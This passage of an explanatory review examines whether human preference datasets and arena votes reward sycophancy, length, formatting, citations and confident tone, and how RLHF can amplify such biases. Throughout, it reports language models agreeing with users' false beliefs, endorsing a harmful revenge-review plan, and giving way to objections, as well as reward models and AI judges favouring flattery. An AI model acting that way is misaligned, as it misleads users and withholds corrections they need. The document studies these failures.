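A preference against answers that admit limits is weak evidence of bias, because those answers usually don't do what the user asked. The honest but useless reply about presidential elections in Bai and colleagues' test was one example. The finding about errors is more relevant to whether chosen answers hold up, but, as with the faulty shop script, it doesn't show whether voters missed the errors or noticed and forgave them.

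### Agreement in HH-RLHF

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) carried out the best-known search for it in preference data, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, empathy, concision and authoritativeness. For each trait, the label *φ* was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were equal.

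They then fitted a logistic regression:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, but with differences in traits instead of differences in strength. The regression was Bayesian, which means that it started from an assumption, here that each coefficient was probably close to zero and as likely to be negative as positive, and revised it using the data. This makes the regression less likely to estimate large effects from little evidence.

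The 23 traits predicted 71.3 per cent of choices correctly in a test on 1,000 pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 per cent correctly. So a short list of describable traits predicted these raters' choices almost as well as the much larger model did.

No single trait had a large effect. Having more of one trait raised an answer's chance of being chosen from 50 to at most about 56 per cent (a coefficient of about 0.24), and two traits of that strength would together raise it to about 62 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. In a separate test, people usually chose a correction over a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

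To check the result, Sharma and colleagues repeated the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They also removed the traits one by one to see how much the estimates would change if a relevant trait were missing. Agreement with the user was always among the best predictors, though authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher. These checks are useful, but they can't measure the effect of a trait that wasn't on the list.

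Sharma and colleagues did not think GPT-4's labelling errors were a significant problem, because the dataset was large and labels from Claude 2 gave similar results. A large dataset reduces the effect of random errors on the precision of the estimates, but it doesn't remove errors that GPT-4 and the raters share. If GPT-4 labels a fluent falsehood truthful and a rater chooses it for the same reason, the regression counts that choice as evidence that raters value truth. If Claude 2 made the same mistake, the two sets of labels would still agree. The regression therefore shows only that raters favoured answers GPT-4 labelled truthful.

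The agreement trait has different weaknesses. It combined two questions, one about the user's stated preferences, biases and beliefs and one about implied ones. Sharma and colleagues added the two effects together because the regression could not reliably separate them, which gives agreement some advantage when ranked against traits based on one question. More importantly, the questions cover things that any good answer should do. If a vegetarian asks for dinner ideas, a meatless answer matches the user's preferences better than one with chicken, and a rater who chooses it is not rewarding flattery.

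### Was the user right?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta addressed this problem by checking whether the user's claims deserved agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. It then scored each answer's response to the claim from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for an explicit endorsement.

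| Result | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Margin | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Number of pairs | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |

In every dataset, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding these ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The margins for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore differ because ties were more common in one than in the other.

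The margins depended on what the user had claimed. Some of the main results are below.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
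| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was strongest when the user was right and weakest when the user was wrong on a moral matter. Sensible raters would behave this way, which suggests that much of the agreement effect in Sharma and colleagues' regression was legitimate. HH-RLHF also contains a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena does, so agreeing with the user was often correct.

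The Chatbot Arena results are harder to excuse, since the largest margin there, +23.4 per cent, was for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. In an example Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote to illustrate this type of claim, a tenant whose daughter fell ill after the landlord ignored black mould plans to open several accounts and wreck the landlord's online ratings. A sycophantic answer sympathises and approves the plan, while a better one sympathises and suggests a single honest review with evidence. An angry tenant would understandably vote for the sycophantic answer.

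That margin is uncertain, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported every category with more than 100 pairs, and in a category near that minimum the margin could easily be off by ten points in either direction. It is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the largest of many rough figures.

### Undue agreement and needless challenge

An answer can be somewhat agreeable without being faulty, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recorded two specific faults: agreeing with a claim that needed correction, and strongly challenging a claim that was right. In most pairs, the two answers did not differ on either fault. The table shows how often raters chose the faulty answer when only one of the two had the fault.

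| Fault in one of the two answers | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when it should have corrected the user | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Challenged a user who was right | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that preference data teaches models to flatter. The effect is indeed small. The preferred answer was only about two percentage points more likely to show undue agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and there was almost no difference in Community Alignment. But raters who reliably rejected undue agreement would have chosen it much less than half the time, and the raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose it slightly more often than not. Training on these choices therefore would not teach a model to correct its users.

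Raters did much better at rejecting needless challenges than at rejecting mistaken agreement, but a taste for flattery isn't needed to explain the difference. Users who are right often know it and can see that a challenge is mistaken, while users who are wrong usually don't realise it, so an answer that agrees with them looks correct. We would therefore expect this pattern if many raters wanted accurate answers and judged accuracy by their own beliefs. Some may also want flattery, but these figures don't separate the two motives.

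The grader's errors matter here because the differences are so small. Three members of the team labelled 299 answers. The grader flagged all 131 that at least two of them considered undue agreement, but it also flagged 24 of the 168 (14 per cent) that they considered acceptable. In the earlier formula, *h* is 1 and *f* is 0.14, so errors that affected chosen and rejected answers equally would shrink the true difference by about a seventh. But if false alarms were a couple of points more common among chosen answers, they could account for the whole two-point difference. Checks with two other language models confirmed the direction of the overall agreeableness margins, which is somewhat reassuring.

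The researchers labelled conversations by stakes, meaning how much harm the wrong response could do. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because voters favoured agreement most where a mistake could do the most harm. But high-stakes conversations also tend to be about different subjects, which could explain the rise, and the opposite result in HH-RLHF is evidence against a general rule.

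The margin also varied with the user's attitude. When users with a valid claim were defensive or wanted validation, it was about 20 points in both HH-RLHF and the arena. When arena users with an invalid claim invited criticism, it was −3.5 points, so voters slightly favoured the answer that challenged them more. This fits the arena's design, in which users vote on answers to their own messages.

Even Community Alignment's results are less reassuring when broken down than on average. Among annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1 per cent for invalid factual claims and only +3.4 per cent for valid ones. The figure for invalid claims comes from 375 pairs, or 125 choices among four answers, which is too few to be confident about, but it hints that this dataset has the problem too.

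Neither study settles how much raters value agreement for its own sake. Sharma and colleagues controlled for other traits, such as how well written or empathetic an answer was, but did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did separate them, but did not adjust their margins for other traits. An answer that endorses a bad plan may also be longer and friendlier, or include the help the user asked for, and raters could prefer it for any of these reasons. A regression that controls for the other traits and estimates separate agreement coefficients for valid and invalid claims would be a better test than either study.

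### Self-image and traits nobody listed

A user may also want approval for how they have behaved. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study what they call social sycophancy, which is excessive validation of the image users want to have of themselves. For example, someone who asks whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding may hear only that they were right to put themselves first. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found slightly higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones in four datasets. The Meta results show about the same pattern, using a different definition of the problem.

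All of these studies began with a list of traits that the researchers suspected mattered. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead identified traits from the data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks a complicated numerical description of a text into a small number of recurring features. They then described the features in words and tested which ones predicted people's choices. Across seven datasets, a small number of these readable features had most of the predictive power of an opaque model.

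With this method, Movva and colleagues found preferences that a list about tone and agreement could easily miss. Arena voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The dislike of admitted limits that Li and colleagues reported may therefore be partly a dislike of refusals rather than of modesty about facts. Movva and colleagues also found that Reddit users preferred informal answers and jokes, whereas annotators in HH-RLHF disliked them, so a coefficient from one dataset can't be assumed to hold for people in general.

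Letting traits emerge from the data can reveal that voters like a certain kind of answer, and the description of a trait may make that preference look suspicious, but someone still has to check whether those answers were right.

### When training amplifies a small bias

Training pushes a model towards high-scoring answers, so even a preference of a few points can have a large effect if the push is strong. This became a practical problem in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic.

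Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They begin with the standard mathematical ideal of RLHF, which raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. After training, the probability of each answer *y* is proportional to

P_before(*y*) × e^(β*r*(*y*))

where *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. If every answer that agrees with the user scores Δ more than every answer that corrects the user, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ).

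Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55 per cent of the time, as they did in Chatbot Arena when one answer showed undue agreement. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If a model agreed with a false belief 20 per cent of the time before training, training on this same preference would raise that rate to 23 per cent if β were 1, 41 per cent if it were 5, and 65 per cent if it were 10. If raters slightly favoured corrections instead, training would reduce agreement in the same way.

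The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model agrees with a particular falsehood. If it almost never does, training has few agreeing answers to favour, and a moderate reward gap has little effect. The danger is greatest for false beliefs that the model sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects.

Agreeing answers don't all get the same reward, so an average preference can mislead. For example, if nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat the correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 2 per cent of the time, agreeing answers win 54 per cent of comparisons. But their average reward is slightly below the correction's, because the fawning answer scores 3.9 lower than the correction and the others score only 0.4 higher. Very light training would therefore make agreement slightly less common. With β at 1, training would nearly eliminate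 the fawning answer and favour the other nine, raising the odds of agreement by about 35 per cent. So we can't predict the effect of training on a dataset from its win-loss margin alone.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or questioned the AI's first reply. For each question, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30 to 40 per cent the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

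Shapira and colleagues had a model write *N* answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure known as best-of-*N*. As *N* grew, undue agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it, as predicted, and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the reward caused the change, but it doesn't show how often users would meet the problem, because the researchers planted a mistake in every prompt.

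Results from a real assistant were mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that two forms of sycophancy increased during the training of Claude 2: giving warmer feedback on work that the user liked, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. However, when they used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often and were less likely to adopt the user's wrong answer to a question. Both problems fell further when they prompted the reward model to value truth. The reward model had learned from AI judgments as well as human ones, so none of these effects can be credited to human raters alone.

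Some sycophancy also appears before models are trained on preference data. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to released assistants. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, every base model moved towards the claim, and moved further if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When a user simply objected to an answer the model had already given, base models mostly kept their answer, while every later version gave way more often.

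Some of the later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, but had not yet been trained on preferences. A model can therefore begin giving way to objections before preference training starts. The example answers may come from assistants that were themselves trained on human choices, so preference data could still have contributed. But the findings of Yao and colleagues mean that a finished assistant's sycophancy is poor evidence of what its raters preferred.

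Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias in preference data should be strongest when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answers, because a rater with a mistaken belief will favour an answer that shares it. They have not tested this. Prompt writers rate the answers in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and these datasets have larger agreement margins than Community Alignment. That fits the idea, but the datasets differ in many other respects. Community Alignment would allow a fairer test because its annotators rated answers both to set prompts and to prompts they wrote themselves. Researchers could check whether the same people were more inclined to choose undue agreement when the claim was their own.

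## Votes checked against separate measures of correctness

An agreeable or well-formatted answer may also be correct, so a preference for such answers doesn't show how often it leads voters to choose a wrong one. To count those cases, researchers need a correctness label, a separate judgment of whether each answer was right.

The table below uses invented figures. In each of 1,000 comparisons, exactly one answer is correct and one is more polished than the other.

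| Invented example | Voter chose the polished answer | Voter chose the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Polished answer correct | 510 | 90 |
| Plain answer correct | 180 | 220 |

With the labels, a researcher can see that 180 of the 690 votes for the polished answer were cast when it was wrong. The researcher could not learn this from the total of 690 votes out of 1,000, because voters who always picked the correct answer would produce the same total if the polished answer were correct 690 times.

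The labels also help to distinguish a preference for polish from carelessness. Voters made a mistake 15 per cent of the time when the polished answer was correct (90 of 600) and 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong (180 of 400). Careless voters who ignored polish would make mistakes equally often in both cases.

A Bradley-Terry model converts these rates into one weight for correctness and one for polish. When one answer has both advantages, the weights add up to the natural logarithm of 510/90, or 1.73. When each answer has one advantage, the correctness weight minus the polish weight equals the natural logarithm of 220/180, or 0.20. Correctness therefore has a weight of 0.97 and polish 0.77, so these imaginary voters care about polish roughly four-fifths as much as they do about correctness.

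### Arena's fact-check

Chatbot Arena's early check of its votes is now mainly of historical interest. Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, read the answers without knowing which model wrote them, checked the facts with search engines and marked the answer they preferred. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

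| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters and expert 1 agreed | Voters and expert 2 agreed | The two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues say most of the disagreement between experts came from prompts with no single right answer. They report that experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 points more than they agreed with voters, and attribute this gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

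The gap comes almost entirely from the comparisons against Llama-2-13B, where the experts agreed with each other about 14 percentage points more often than with voters. In the comparisons against GPT-3.5-Turbo, the difference was about one point, and the second expert agreed with the voters more often than with the first expert. With only 160 comparisons, each of these figures could be off by five points or more.

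The experts chose GPT-4-Turbo in 83 to 89 per cent of comparisons, while voters chose it in 76 to 81 per cent. This gap would appear if some voters chose weaker models for their style. It would also appear if voters sometimes clicked carelessly, because a strong model loses more votes than it gains from random mistakes.

Chiang and colleagues' check therefore doesn't provide the numbers for a table like the invented one. It shows that a careful reader would reverse a fair number of votes, but not whether the answers with overlooked errors were the more polished ones. The experts' preferences after checking the facts also aren't quite correctness labels, because an expert could notice a small mistake in a thorough answer and still prefer it.

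### Citations in Search Arena

Some chatbots search the web and cite the pages they used, which gives voters a way to check an answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) opened a separate tab for such chatbots on the Chatbot Arena site and collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models between 18 March and 8 May 2025.

The researchers included differences between the two answers in a Bradley-Terry model, as LMSYS had done for style. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which on LMSYS's scale means that an answer one standard deviation ahead in citations has 23 per cent higher odds of winning. The effect was largest when users wanted an analysis and was not statistically clear when they wanted practical guidance, such as help with debugging.

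Voters tended to favour longer answers (coefficient 0.334), but less so when the user wanted to look up a fact (0.156). They also tended to favour answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media, and to vote against those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found sensible reasons for the votes. The Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old for a question about recent news.

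An answer with more citations might simply be better researched, so Miroyan and colleagues checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. They sampled about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages. After they dropped conversations with pages they couldn't retrieve, 780 conversations and more than 20,000 web documents remained.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and matched each claim to its citation. It then read the cited page and labelled it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. Human experts checked some of the labels. Miroyan and colleagues counted the citations of each type in each answer and put the three counts into the regression.

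The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no statistically clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations, and that the mere presence of citations may influence them.

That is what we would expect if few voters opened the links. Answers had about six citations on average, so checking both would have meant reading around a dozen pages. A voter who opens none of them can count the citations but can't judge their quality. This result is among the arena findings that come closest to demonstrating surface appeal directly, because the labels measure something voters could have checked.

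Both coefficients may include some of the effect of answer length, though. Longer answers make more claims and so tend to have more citations of every type, and Miroyan and colleagues describe adding only the three citation counts to this regression. The "irrelevant" label also covers errors of different severity. When the researchers looked at these citations, some were invented connections, but others accompanied claims that the chatbot had inferred from the page and that differed from it only subtly. Contradicting citations are rare, so the regression can't estimate their effect precisely.

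More importantly, whether a citation supports a claim doesn't determine whether the claim is true. An answer can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia but cite an irrelevant page about kangaroos. Another can repeat a health myth and cite a blog that supports it. The coefficients therefore show that voters rewarded poor citations, but not that they rewarded wrong answers.

In another experiment, with more encouraging results, Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary arena twice, once with web search and once without, and hid the citations. Voters showed no clear preference across 544 comparisons, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the one without, and 245 ties. But on requests to look up a fact, they favoured the version with search (p = 0.012). Search also greatly improved the accuracy of Gemini models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual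 questions. Voters therefore seem to have noticed some of the benefit of search even without citations to count. They may have done so only indirectly, for example through exact dates and figures, which can also make a wrong answer look convincing.

Factual accuracy, as measured by SimpleQA, also explains little of the ranking in Search Arena. All ten search models that Miroyan and colleagues tested answered between 89 and 93 per cent of SimpleQA's questions correctly, yet their win rates in Search Arena ranged from 29 to 67 per cent. Voters may have had good reasons to favour some models over others, since only about a fifth of their requests were for a single fact. As with Compar:IA's benchmark comparison, these figures describe whole models, so they can't show whether any particular vote went to a wrong answer.

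Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one, and they describe their analysis as correlational. Three experts judged 100 comparisons for them and agreed with the users 68 per cent of the time when neither group declared a tie. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because only the user knows what they were asking for.

### Raters who label correctness themselves

A cheaper way to get correctness labels is to ask the raters for them, as in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), four people judged each comparison, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each person said which answer was more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and which they preferred overall.

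In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to test the rule that a rater should prefer an answer overall if it is better on at least one of the three criteria and worse on none. They examined 2,707 judgments in which the rule picked a winner both from the rater's own ratings and from the average ratings of the other three people. The rule wrongly predicted the rater's overall choice in 16 cases (0.6 per cent) when applied to the rater's own ratings, and in 780 cases (28.8 per cent) when applied to the other people's average. Using one other person's ratings instead of the average gave almost the same gap.

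The rater's near-perfect consistency makes their truthfulness rating a poor check on their vote. They may have judged each criterion carefully and then added up the results, or they may have decided which answer they liked and marked it as better on everything. Either way, a rater fooled by a fluent falsehood would label it truthful and also prefer it, so the label and the vote would share a mistake. GPT-4's labels and the raters' choices could share mistakes in the same way in Sharma and colleagues' regression.

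Ratings from other people are more independent, but they don't establish which answer is correct either. People can disagree because they want different things from an answer, and all four raters can share a misconception. A better use of MultiPref would be to measure how often two of the raters chose the answer that the other two, who have relevant degrees, had marked as less truthful. Researchers could then check whether this happened more often when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted.

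Comparisons are most informative when one answer is more truthful and the other is more helpful, because the rater has to give up one for the other. Pan and colleagues took up to four early choices of this kind from each of 80 raters and worked out which weights on the three criteria could explain them. They used these weights to make predictions for 106 later choices that the simple rule had left open, and 16 of the predictions (15 per cent) were wrong. Raters therefore seem fairly consistent in how they trade one criterion against another. But consistency doesn't show which criterion they care about more, and the truthfulness ratings are still the raters' own judgments.

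HelpSteer2 has a similar limitation. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes it as 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators, whose preferences diverged in 24 per cent of cases. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that the annotators also scored correctness and verbosity separately. In a regression of preference on both scores, the ratio of the coefficients would show how much a change in verbosity matters compared with a one-point loss of correctness. But if the same annotators supplied the preferences and the scores, the ratio would be based on how correct the answers seemed to them.

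The way a dataset combines its annotators' judgments can also hide errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later dataset in the series, had three to five annotators judge each pair and averaged the three scores that agreed most. If three annotators missed a bug and preferred answer A, while two found it and preferred B, the three who missed it would determine the label. The dataset also leaves out pairs on which the closest three scores still differed widely, partly because such disagreement suggests that some annotators missed something important. Excluding these pairs is reasonable for training data, but it removes some of the cases in which a correctness check would be most interesting.

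### Votes after running the code

Voters can learn a good deal about whether code is correct by running it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents an arena that runs two models' programs for them. It shows the results side by side once both programs have finished, so that voters don't favour the faster model. Before voting, they can click around in the finished web page or game and edit the code.

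In five months, the site collected 14,123 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which code had run. Visitors could also vote separately on correctness, efficiency, maintainability and other criteria.

To see whether running the code mattered, Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 language models to predict whether each vote was for A, B or a tie, first from the conversation alone and then with the results of running the code. Thirteen predicted better with the results. GPT-4o, for example, went from 54.6 to 63.8 per cent correct, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 56.7 to 62.3. Two versions of InternVL3 got worse, which may reflect their ability to interpret screenshots more than how people voted.

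This suggests that the votes depended on what the programs did, and that visitors would have missed some of it by only reading the code. It doesn't show that the votes tracked correctness. The results often included screenshots, so a visitor could prefer a web page for its looks, just as they might prefer an answer for its looks. The improvement was largest for diagrams and games, where appearance matters a lot, and smaller for problem-solving tasks. Some visitors may therefore have switched from judging the look of the code to judging the look of its output. A better study would have the same visitors vote before and after running the code, and would run hidden tests on both programs.

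Running a program once also reveals only the faults that appear immediately. In the online shop example, a visitor could enter a few orders, see each filed under the right number, and vote for the script that would start overwriting orders three months later.

### What raters say they value

Raters may reward length and formatting because they care less about accuracy than researchers assume. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what people said they valued with what they rewarded. They used PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which people rated the importance of several qualities in an AI's answers before talking to any models. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

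On average, these people rated the importance of helpful, relevant answers at 89.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and that of factual, informative answers at 88.7. The survey had no question about length. Each person then wrote prompts and scored up to four answers to each from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, after adjusting for the model and other features, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. The difference was 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings.

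People who said a quality mattered more to them gave hardly any extra weight to the text feature Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent it (p = 0.30). But the text features were too crude to show whether people know what they want. The measure for factual, informative answers counted numbers and capitalised words, and it had almost no relation to how factual people thought an answer was.

When Chen and colleagues instead used other participants' opinions of each model, people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong in it. So their stated priorities were real, but they applied to qualities as people perceived them.

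Longer answers tended to seem more factual and informative to the people who chose them, so someone who valued accuracy could still reward length. In this dataset, longer answers may often have been better informed, since the median answer was only 57 words long and the survey asked about "factual" and "informative" together. Nobody checked the facts independently, so the data can't show how often length misled people.

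Asking people to explain their choices wouldn't solve this problem. Their reasons closely matched their ratings of the chosen answer's qualities, but had little to do with measured differences such as length. A rater who says "I chose this one because it was factual" may be reporting their impression accurately without knowing that the answer's length helped to create it. People were better at describing concrete preferences. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

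### Errors without dates

Even a perfect correctness label would not record when an error causes harm. A script that crashes on the first order and one that overwrites old orders after three months would both be labelled "incorrect". If voters rejected the first script more often than the second, the labels would not explain the difference. Likewise, the weight of 0.97 on correctness in the invented table could be an average of a strong dislike of immediate failures and near indifference to later ones.

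A label made at rating time also doesn't guarantee that an answer will stay correct. A script can pass every test today and fail next year because an online service it depends on has changed. To find out when an error took effect and what its consequences were, researchers would need labels made after the answers were used.

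## Experiments that vary the presentation or plant errors

Correctness labels can show that voters chose a wrong answer, but not whether its presentation persuaded them. The more polished answer in a pair may also be more complete, and collections of votes rarely contain the same content in two styles. An experimenter can create such a pair by rewriting one answer with a different length, layout or tone, then ask people to choose between the versions.

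Two versions of one answer come from the same model and are equally complete, so only the length term bL remains in the earlier formula, s_A − s_B + bL + wC. If people choose one version more often, its length is the reason. In practice, a rewrite usually changes the content a little, so the quality of these experiments depends on how well the rewrites preserve the content.

An experimenter can also keep the style the same and plant an error to measure how much the mistake lowers an answer's rating. If the rating drops only a little, raters may have missed the mistake, or seen it and not minded.

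### Padding, layout and flattery

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o answer short questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and rewrote the result to remove it. For each feature, three paid crowdworkers compared the two rewrites in each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Because both versions were rewrites, any side effects of rewriting should have appeared in both.

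People chose the longer version only 33.7 per cent of the time. Most of the extra words were padding, because the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. In the paper's example, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training".

If people dislike length that adds nothing, the positive length coefficients in arenas probably reflect the extra content of longer answers. Hu and colleagues' experiment with answers pasted three times over suggested the same, but it used GPT-4 as the judge rather than people.

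Two things limit what this result shows. The crowdworkers had to justify each choice in writing, whereas an arena visitor can vote at a glance, and hasty voters may be more inclined to pick the longer answer. Majority voting also exaggerates preferences. If every judge leaned the same way, this result would require only about 61 per cent of individual judgments to favour the shorter version.

Jargon shows a similar contrast. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4 per cent of the time. In the experiment, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9 per cent of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers may often accompany real expertise, which would explain the slight preference for jargon in the collection.

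For layout, by contrast, the reward models in the study and people both preferred the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time. This suggests that the associations between formatting and votes in Compar:IA are at least partly causal. However, where the paper's appendix should give the instruction for removing structure, it repeats the one for removing flattery. This is probably a misprint, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the two versions may not have differed as intended.

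To test flattery, the team generated 100 questions containing an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o made the answers more agreeable by validating the user's view and mirroring their language. People chose the flattering version about half the time.

This rules out a strong general taste for flattery among these judges, but not a weak one. Only 85 pairs had a clear majority, so the true figure could be about ten points higher or lower. That range includes the 59 per cent calculated from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, excluding ties. The answers also flattered other people's opinions rather than the judges' own, and that kind of flattery is easy to resist.

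The three judges of each flattery pair agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance. The even split therefore arose either because most judges had no firm preference or because some people like this style and others don't. If the judges had all liked the same half of the flattering answers, they would have agreed more often.

Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, far more often than people did.

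### Errors in an assertive tone

A confident tone may affect whether people notice mistakes as well as how much they like an answer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with five language models that are now old. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Before each request, the researchers inserted a hidden instruction about style. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable. A third was to use simple words suitable for a child, and a fourth was to use an expert's technical language.

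One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers. A separate group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked. The researchers then carefully checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table shows how often the crowdworkers and the researchers found factual errors, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

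| Style of the answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors | Researchers found factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors in ordinary answers and a larger share in assertive ones. The assertive tone widened the gap between the error rates that crowdworkers and researchers reported from about 16 percentage points to 22. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about a fifth of the errors in ordinary answers, less than a tenth in assertive ones and a little over half in cautious ones.

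The instructions told the raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair, which left little time to look anything up.

The content of the answers varied along with their tone in this experiment. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so they contained fewer errors. Tone therefore may not explain the whole change in the gap. The 300 answers were also spread over five styles, with about 60 for each, so any one percentage could be off by about ten points.

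The researchers found about twice as many faulty answers among the assertive ones as among the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found less than a third as many among the assertive ones as among the cautious ones. Differences in content alone don't easily explain this, because they should have moved both counts in the same direction. The complexity instructions had no such effect, since crowdworkers reported about as many errors in simple answers as in complex ones.

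Hosking and colleagues found the same pattern for answers that misrepresented the material in the request, such as a summary that changed what an article reported. The researchers found this fault in 14.6 per cent of cautious answers and 19.3 per cent of assertive ones, while crowdworkers marked it in 8.5 and 2.6 per cent. The crowdworkers could have caught these errors without a web search, because the material was on the screen.

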